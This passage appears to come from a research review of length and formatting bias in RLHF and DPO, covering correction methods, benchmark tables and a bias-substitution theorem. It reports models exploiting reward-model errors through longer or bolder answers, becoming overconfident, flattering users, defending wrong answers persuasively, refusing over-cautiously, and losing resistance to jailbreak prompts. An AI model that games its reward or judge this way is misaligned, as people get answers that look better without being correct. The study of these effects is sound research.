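where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Unlike a correlation, it also captures relationships that do not follow a straight line.

Across a standard set of test answers, the correlation between reward and length fell only slightly, from 0.533 to 0.468. These answers belong to many different prompts, so this figure may understate the change within pairs of answers to the same prompt.

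Li and colleagues used the reward model for PPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The trained model won 56.25% of MT-Bench comparisons with its starting point, while a model trained with a widely used open reward model won 49.4%. The starting model is the right one to compare against, but MT-Bench has only 160 turns, so the standard error is about four points. The paper also doesn't report answer lengths for this test.

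The paper does report lengths for Arena-Hard. The corrected model, trained from the already preference-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged 679 tokens and had a 54.3% win rate against a "baseline" that averaged 754 tokens. The paper does not make clear whether this baseline is the starting model or one trained with an ordinary reward. If it is the starting model, training improved the model while making its answers 10% shorter.

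### Why DPO lengthens answers

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, and it is less obvious why it would lengthen answers than why PPO would. PPO keeps generating new answers and can drift towards lengths at which the reward model's scores are unreliable, whereas DPO trains only on a fixed set of pairs.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which preferred answers were slightly longer than rejected ones. The averages were 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in dialogues collected by Anthropic, and 37.9 and 35.2 in Reddit summaries. After DPO on these pairs, Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

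Part of the explanation is the effect in the earlier example, where a 60% preference for long answers led to a model that wrote them 98% of the time. This effect grows as β shrinks, and Park and colleagues found longer answers at smaller β. But many answers were also longer than almost any in the training pairs, so the model had extended a slight preference for length to lengths that no labeler had judged.

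Park and colleagues tested this using the reward that a DPO model implies, β log[π(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x)]. This reward had little or no relationship with length on answers from the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the model's own answers. They conclude that DPO exploits errors outside its training data, as PPO does.

Some of that relationship probably comes from how the implied reward is calculated. It is a sum over tokens, and in text the trained model generates, each token adds a positive amount on average (the expected total is β times the KL divergence). Longer answers therefore tend to have a higher implied reward in any model that differs from its starting point, whatever it has learned about length. This could also explain why the pattern persisted in models trained with a length correction.

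To make that correction, Park and colleagues subtract α points per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and derive DPO again. The loss becomes

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_SFT(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_SFT(y_l | x)] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)),

where |y| is an answer's length in tokens. The plus sign may look like a bonus for long answers, but it has the opposite effect. When the preferred answer is longer, the added term already accounts for part of its win, and the model has less left to learn from that pair. Suppose α is 0.01 and training has just begun. If the winner is 50 tokens longer, the formula already gives it a 62% chance of winning. If it is 50 tokens shorter, its chance is 38%, and the pair changes the model 1.65 times as strongly. In the earlier example with a 60% preference for long answers, setting the length difference to be worth 0.41 points would leave the SFT model's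 mix of short and long answers unchanged.

GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the data. At the same β, the correction shortened answers considerably without significantly changing the win rate. In one run on the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within a tenth of the first pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The corrected model improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

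The largest gains at equal length come from a different comparison, between corrected models trained with a low β and ordinary DPO at β = 0.5. Their answers were about the same length, but the corrected models' win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. Since a high β keeps a model near its starting point, this comes close to comparing a lot of preference training with very little. The result supports the view that DPO teaches more than length, but the comparison does not include the SFT model itself.

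The correction has worked less well elsewhere. Li and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 SFT model with ordinary DPO, Park and colleagues' version, and DPO with an information term of their own. On Arena-Hard, the resulting models won 38.6%, 41.0% and 45.3% of comparisons, respectively, against a model the table labels "Base". If "Base" is the SFT model, all three methods made it worse, and correcting for length only made the decline smaller.

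### Corrected rewards on stronger models

A reward model can also stay as it is while researchers correct its scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* replaces each score with

r(x, y) − E[r | length close to |y|],

so an answer earns credit only for scoring higher than others of its length. To estimate the average, the method fits a line through the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. The method assumes that true quality is on average the same at every length, so it also removes any credit that longer answers deserved.

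Other researchers had already sampled, from the models to be tuned, five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The team used the corrected scores to pick the best and worst answer to each prompt and trained on those pairs with DPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct began with a length-controlled win rate of 23.9% on AlpacaEval and answers of 1,967 characters. Training on pairs picked with the ordinary scores raised the win rate to 41.8% and the length to 2,404 characters. With the corrected scores, the win rate rose to 51.4% and the length fell to 1,867 characters. Subtracting one point per thousand characters did nearly as well, with a win rate of 50.0% and answers of 1,989 characters. However, such a penalty can make training favor other features instead, such as formatting.

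This is a large improvement over the starting model, and the answers are slightly shorter. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through preference tuning, so the experiment shows that *further* preference tuning can improve a model without lengthening its answers.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, start from an SFT model. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer answer had won and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers, either changing the length but keeping the content, for example by adding or removing filler, or keeping the length but making the content worse. They took it as a sign of length bias if a reward model scored answer A above answer B, but scored A below B once A was rewritten to B's length. By this test, 47% of the pairs showed length bias. They then trained the reward model to score B above the shortened A, and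 the original A above its version with worse content.

The new labels rely on the strong assumption that B was better than the shortened A, but nobody asked people to compare the two. If shortening removed something useful, the original label preferring A may have been correct.

PPO started from an SFT version of OpenLLaMA-3B. The table gives its results on AlpacaEval against Llama 2 7B Chat.

| | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
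|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 2,061 characters | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 2,048 characters | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO, *ODIN* reward | 1,026 characters | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| PPO, rewritten pairs | 1,118 characters | 32.6% | 37.2% |

The model trained on rewritten pairs beat the SFT model by almost seven points before any adjustment for length, although its answers were 46% shorter. The *ODIN* model's answers were about equally short but scored very badly, so shortness alone does not explain the gain. The *ODIN* result also shows that a correction can fail when other researchers rebuild it on a different model.

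It is less clear what the language model learned from the successful reward model. On RewardBench, where random guessing scores 50%, that reward model's accuracy was 50.6%, and the *ODIN* version's was 49.6%. A reward model that close to chance on a general test may still give useful feedback on one model's answers. But PPO might also have helped for reasons unrelated to the reward's accuracy, and Kim and colleagues do not report a run with random rewards that could rule this out.

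*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (September 2026) goes further by paying models to be brief. It builds on group-based reinforcement learning of the same kind as GRPO, where an answer's lead over its group's average reward is its advantage A. The method changes the advantage to

A′ = A + λ · h,

where h ranges from 0 to 1 and is positive only for answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such answers. The bonus strength λ shrinks when the good answers differ clearly in quality.

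Adjusting the reward itself for length is riskier because it can make training discourage good answers. Suppose an answer's reward is 0.03 above its group's average. If the adjustment lowers that reward by 0.05 more than it lowers the average, the answer's advantage becomes negative. The method from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* multiplies each reward by a factor that depends on length, and in the team's tests it reversed the sign of about 12% of advantages.

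The team tested the new method on two released assistants, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Scores are averages over three benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 judged two of them.

| | Qwen3-4B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.5, 3,792 tokens | 43.0, 6,571 tokens |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 32.0, 4,207 tokens | 60.3, 7,199 tokens |
| With the bonus for brevity | 32.3, 2,845 tokens | 60.0, 4,904 tokens |

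Both models improved greatly while writing about 25% fewer tokens. The token counts include the reasoning that the models write before answering, so the final answers could have become longer even as the totals fell. This makes the result weaker evidence about a judge's preference for length. The gains were also uneven. On Qwen3-4B, the creative writing score rose from 16.5 to 50.5, while the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 29.2 to 26.0.

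### Against the starting model at similar length

The next table shows how often each model beats its starting model, for the studies where this can be measured or estimated. The ordinary PPO figures in the first three rows come from direct comparisons. The other figures are Bradley–Terry estimates, which are based on length-controlled win rates in the last two rows.

| | Change in length after correction | Ordinary tuning | Corrected tuning |
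|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, balanced data (Singhal and colleagues) | −27% | 58% | 65% |
| *WebGPT*, *ODIN* reward (Bu and colleagues) | +4% | 67% | 66% |
| *WebGPT*, balanced data (Bu and colleagues) | −37% | 67% | 58% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, rewritten pairs (Kim and colleagues) | −46% | 53% | 58% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, *ODIN* reward (Kim and colleagues) | −50% | 53% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, calibrated scores (*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*) | −5% | 70% | 77% |
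| Gemma 2 9B, length penalty (*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*) | −2% | 66% | 70% |

In six of the seven cases, the corrected model beats its starting model with answers that are shorter or only slightly longer. Where the answers are shorter, a judge who always chose the longer answer would have preferred the starting model. The size of the gains is much less certain, because language models did all the judging and three of the six successes come from teams testing their own methods, who had a reason to keep adjusting until the method worked.

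Only the first five rows start from SFT models, and only the second compares answers of nearly equal length. That row is the best available evidence on the question, but it relies on an indirect estimate through a third model. Bu and colleagues already have the answers needed for a direct test, since their SFT and *ODIN* models averaged 198 and 206 tokens on the same questions. People could compare those two sets of answers without any further model training.

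## Whether the gains that remain are gains in quality

Most of the corrected models in the previous section beat their starting models with little or no extra length. Their answers may be better, or the models may have learned another surface feature that judges like, such as bullet points or a confident tone. Win rates can't distinguish these possibilities, because a judge who likes bullet points may prefer an answer that has them even if its content is no better. Tests with right and wrong answers can show whether the models give more correct answers, but they cover only part of what people want from an assistant.

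### Lists, bold text and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much formatting affects the choices of judges and reward models. The researchers collected answers that contained a feature such as bold text, removed the feature, and had each judge choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs per feature and counted ties as half, so a judge unaffected by the feature would choose the version with it 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with lists 76%. Five of six open preference models also chose bold text at least 77% of the time. One of these was a version of another, retrained on data meant to remove several known biases. It chose lists 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the original.

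People also favor formatted answers, but less strongly. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 39% of winning answers contained a list, compared with 32% of losing ones. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers, compared with 43% and 17% when GPT-4 judged answers on AlpacaEval. Better models may use more formatting, so these gaps don't isolate its effect as the paired test does.

Formatting can also outweigh content. Given two answers to a question about the length of a building's shadow, GPT-4 preferred answer B, whose mathematics was slightly more rigorous. It switched to answer A once A had bold text.

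A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing the formatting feature from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version won. Without these additions, the reward model chose lists 51% of the time. It chose them 71.5% of the time when the additions made up 0.14% of the data, and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, additions of 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs the team started with, 0.14% is about 100 pairs.

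Best-of-n sampling exploits these preferences without training the language model. The team drew up to 256 answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and kept the one that scored highest under a reward model with both added biases. The share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose when the reward model was trained without the added pairs.

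Training had a much larger effect. The team used the doubly biased reward model to train an SFT version of Llama 3 8B that almost never used bold text. In iterative DPO, the model repeatedly generates new answers, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The table shows the effect on formatting and on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

| | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
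|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4% | 45% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 27% | 56% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% | 28.8% |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the iterative DPO model would beat the SFT model in about 81% of comparisons at equal length. By a rough calculation, formatting alone might raise the win rate from 50% to 68%, which is more than half of the gain. Iterative DPO added bold text to 26.5% of answers, and GPT-4 Turbo's preference for bold is 39.5 points above an even chance, so bold text would add about 10 points to the win rate. Lists would add about 7. This is probably an overestimate, since many answers with bold text also have lists, and formatting matters most when two answers are otherwise identical. But the calculation leaves out exclamation marks and cheerful openings such as "Sure!", which GPT-4 Turbo also favored.

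The biased reward model only partly explains the formatting. Another team had trained a model from the same SFT checkpoint by iterative DPO, without the planted pairs, and 41.5% of its answers contained bold text. A length-controlled win rate can therefore include a large reward for formatting even when nobody has planted biased pairs in the data.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

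Correcting a reward for one bias can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for this effect. Training still pushes the model toward easy ways to raise its reward. If extra length no longer raises it, the model may rely more on another feature that the reward model scores highly.

They tested this by using GRPO, a group-based reinforcement learning method, to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The reward was the score from one of the Skywork reward models, minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They trained four models at each penalty for 600 steps, with answers limited to 256 tokens.

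They measured accuracy on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering a choice of answers. The model had to state how likely its answer was to be right, and another language model checked the answer. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
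| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The larger penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and was wrong more often. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 71% before training to 65% under the larger penalty. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. How often the model abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them did not change significantly.

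Lamparth and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. Hedging takes words, and earlier studies found that reward models score confident answers higher, so a model trained to be brief can drop its qualifications first without losing reward. However, the experiment does not test whether the reward for confidence caused the change, and rising confidence accounts for only a small part of it. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 without a length penalty to 0.43 with the larger penalty. The fall in accuracy contributed 0.15 of that increase, and the rise in confidence contributed 0.04. A reward for confident wording does not obviously explain why a model would become less accurate on questions such as who wrote a book.

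The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain because the four training runs differed widely. The 95% interval is 0.29 to 0.52.

The choice of reward model matters more for the question of length. Among answers to the same prompt, this model's scores had a correlation with length of only about 0.13, so there was little bias to remove. The larger penalty made answers 11% shorter than they were originally, which goes further than cancelling an incentive to lengthen them. The smaller penalty kept length close to the original, and its effect on accuracy was within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding brevity can do damage, but weaker evidence that only removing a bias toward length does.

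Similar side effects have appeared elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment that applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty to three newer models. GPT-4's preference for the penalized models still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals. They also cite an audit that compared the Skywork reward model's own scores with those of a strong LLM judge. The reward model gave higher scores for ten features that the judge rated unfavorably, including invented supporting details.

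### Why a fixed test set cannot tell

Researchers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by confirming that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still picks the better answer in most pairs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can show whether training with the corrected reward will remove a bias, move it elsewhere or make the model worse. This holds even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer.

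The proof rests on the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(r/β). Training therefore raises whatever earns reward, along with anything that tends to accompany it *in the starting model's own answers*. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, all normally distributed, and the correction removes length. Compared with training on the original reward, the averages change by

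change in quality = −cov(length, quality)/β,

change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence)/β,

where cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. If its longer answers tend to be worse, removing the reward for length improves quality. If they tend to be better, the same correction lowers quality.

The proof constructs four starting models that differ only in these covariances.

| The starting model's longer answers are | Quality after the correction | Confidence after the correction |
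|---|---|---|
| worse, and equally confident | rises | unchanged |
| worse, and more confident | rises | falls |
| slightly better, and more confident | falls | falls |
| better, and equally confident | falls | unchanged |

The test set, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four cases, so the test set scores don't differ between cases. The missing information is how features correlate in the starting model's answers, and answers from other sources don't provide it.

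Substitution, as defined here, is broader than its name suggests because it includes any change in another surface feature. Confidence falls in both of the proof's examples, but if the starting model's longer answers were less confident, it would rise instead and the proof would still hold.

Length can be correlated with flattery in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. Rewarding brevity might therefore encourage flattery, although the finding is only a correlation.

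To tell the cases apart, researchers need answers from a model trained with the original reward and from one trained with the corrected reward, or answers picked by best-of-n under each. They then measure how true quality and the other surface features changed. A second theorem establishes that these measurements are enough, but this is close to true by definition because those changes define the cases. The practical advice is more useful. It recommends using at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Even then, a bias could move to a feature nobody measured.

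The impossibility result has one exception. If the test set consists of the starting model's own answers and the penalty strength β is known, researchers can predict the result of training by reweighting those answers. The prediction becomes unreliable when the trained model favors answers that the starting model rarely writes.

The theorem also doesn't cover win rates between trained models, like those used to assess length corrections in the previous section, because they depend on the trained models' answers. Their weakness is the judge, since GPT-4's ratings may show an improvement if a correction moves training pressure from length to bold text.

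### Published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published length corrections with best-of-64, using answers from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. One was the calibration method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. The other, from Fein, Lamparth and others, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The correlations in the table are among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The length-controlled win rates compare answers picked with the corrected scores to those picked with the uncorrected scores.

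| Reward model | Correlation with length, before | Correlation after calibration | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

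When answers to all prompts were pooled, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n chooses among answers to a single prompt, and there the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three reward models that had mildly favored longer answers favored shorter ones after calibration. On grade-school mathematics problems, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five reward models favoring longer answers.

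Both corrections worsened the choices of the AllenAI model, the only reward model that did not favor length before correction. Calibration also lowered its accuracy on the mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%. Most of the other effects were small. The method from Fein and colleagues did better overall, but some of those researchers also ran the comparison.

They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, including most of those in the previous section. None reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. Twelve showed better results from the trained model but did not track enough other features. Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a trained model's quality. Five had at least one setting in which quality fell, although the evidence for two of them comes from the best-of-64 tests above. None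 of the 30 measured the trained model's confidence.

These verdicts compare corrected tuning with *uncorrected* tuning, so a model that fails by this standard can still be better than the SFT model. Singhal and colleagues' model trained on balanced RLCD data counts as a failure because it won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, but the SFT model won only 37%. The survey gives good reason to doubt that the corrections isolate the effect of length, but it doesn't show that preference tuning taught models only to write longer outputs.

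### Accuracy before and after preference tuning

A longer answer scores no higher on a mathematics test unless the extra working leads to the right result. If preference tuning raises accuracy on such a test, the model has learned at least something beyond how to get higher ratings from the judge.

The best recent comparison is in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which tested SFT versions of two open models, Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, before and after DPO on the developers' own preference data. The table adds the two Llama 3 8B models that Zhang and colleagues trained on repeatedly refreshed answers. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, MATH of competition math problems, and PopQA of factual questions. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer follows precise instructions.

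| | Tülu 3 8B, DPO | OLMo 2 7B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | Llama 3 8B, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.0 → 84.2 | 73.5 → 83.1 | 76.9 → 80.5 | 76.9 → 73.6 |
| MATH | 31.2 → 42.6 | 25.3 → 30.3 | 30.0 → 30.7 | 30.0 → 30.6 |
| MMLU | 66.1 → 69.8 | 61.4 → 61.9 | — | — |
| PopQA | 29.6 → 30.3 | 23.6 → 23.5 | — | — |
| IFEval | 71.3 → 80.4 | 66.5 → 72.3 | — | — |

Preference tuning clearly improved mathematics and instruction-following in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 but barely changed recall of facts. Similarly, the GRPO runs without a length penalty left TriviaQA accuracy at 0.56 and MMLU almost unchanged, although those runs began with a model that was already instruction-tuned. Preference tuning may help a model use information it has already learned without adding much new information.

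The Llama 3 results are much less encouraging. Iterative DPO tripled the length-controlled win rate, but the MATH score rose by less than a point. PPO nearly tripled the win rate, but accuracy on GSM8K fell. Coding scores stayed within a point of the SFT model's. The planted formatting bias may have contributed, and the prompts and preference data differed from those for Tülu 3. Still, the length-controlled win rate can evidently rise a lot with little or no gain in accuracy.

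The corrected version of Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* had one of the best results in the previous section. But according to Lamparth and colleagues, ordinary DPO lowered the original model's average on eight benchmarks, and the correction recovered only part of the loss.

None of these models had training on checkable answers after the preference stage.

### Learning from two weak answers

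Geng and colleagues mainly asked whether preference tuning needs good answers at all. Under their "delta learning hypothesis", a model can learn from the *difference* between two answers even if it could already write something as good as the better one. To test this, they replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs of answers from two small Qwen models. They always ranked the 3-billion-parameter model's answer above the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, without judging individual pairs.

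Tülu 3 improved about as much as with the original data, reaching 42.6% on MATH, 83.4% on GSM8K and 78.6% on IFEval. The Qwen model was already much better at MATH than Tülu 3's SFT version, so this result involves learning from a stronger teacher. Pairs from two small Llama models give a cleaner test, because the better of the two scored 75.7% on GSM8K, slightly below Tülu 3's 76.0%. Training on its answers as the preferred ones still raised Tülu 3 to 81.5%.

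A bias towards length in the pairs is an unlikely explanation, because the preferred answers were shorter on average. In the Qwen pairs they averaged 709 tokens and the rejected answers 777. In the Llama pairs the averages were 779 and 1,041. But Geng and colleagues suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, which would raise the rejected averages. The preferred answer may still have been longer in many ordinary pairs. In some of the Qwen pairs the team inspected, the larger model gave more detail, or wrote out its reasoning while the smaller one gave only the result.

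Some of the improvement in mathematics could therefore come from longer answers after all, because a model that shows its working makes fewer mistakes.

Reversing the preferences helps rule out the possibility, raised earlier for PPO, that the gains come from training in general. In a separate experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When it was trained on the opposite preference, the average fell to 63.2. Both changes are small, but their directions fit the hypothesis.

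The same mechanism also works for features of no value. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two. The average number of headings per answer rose from 5.9 to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Training with the preference reversed gave an average of 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings gave 6.1. DPO had pushed the model in the direction of the preference, far beyond any example in the data. A small difference in length between preferred and rejected answers could have the same effect, which would help explain why Park and colleagues' DPO models wrote answers much longer than their training examples.

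The team also had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs. The original labels treated the larger model's answer as better, and GPT-4o agreed in 80.5% of cases. Training on GPT-4o's labels made answers about 200 characters longer than training on the original labels did, but it did not improve overall performance. MATH accuracy was two points lower, and the score on a truthfulness test was almost five points higher.

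### How accuracy compares with judged gains

The gains in accuracy are real, but they are much smaller than the gains that judges report. Suppose a judge always prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one and otherwise chooses at random. The tuned model's win rate is then

50% + (tuned accuracy − SFT accuracy)/2.

Tülu 3's improvement over its SFT version is equivalent to a win rate of 54% on GSM8K and 56% on MATH. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate rose from 12.2% to 32.8%, which implies it would beat the SFT version about 78% of the time at equal length.

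The two kinds of test use different prompts, so subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless. AlpacaEval mostly contains open-ended requests, and an answer can become clearer, more complete or better suited to the reader without becoming more correct. The comparison does show that little of what judges reward at equal length comes directly from checkable accuracy. The rest could be quality that these benchmarks don't measure, or surface features that controlling for length doesn't remove.

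Human judges would not fully settle whether the remaining gains are gains in quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers more persuasively. After RLHF, people with limited time approved of the models' answers more often, but the correctness of those answers hardly changed.

### Harmlessness

Preference tuning usually lengthens answers, but in Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness experiment, the reward favored shorter answers and PPO did not lengthen them. The effect on length therefore depends on what the reward favors, and extra length can't explain a higher harmlessness score in this experiment. The score could still rise through another shortcut, such as refusing requests that deserved an answer.

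Safety tests can also show losses that ordinary win rates miss. After DPO on its developers' preference data, Tülu 3 refused unsafe requests about as often as before, with its average score going from 96.2 to 95.6. But its resistance to prompts designed to get around its safety training fell from 90.1 to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that the choice of training prompts caused the drop, since models trained on their weak pairs from the same prompts also became less safe on average.
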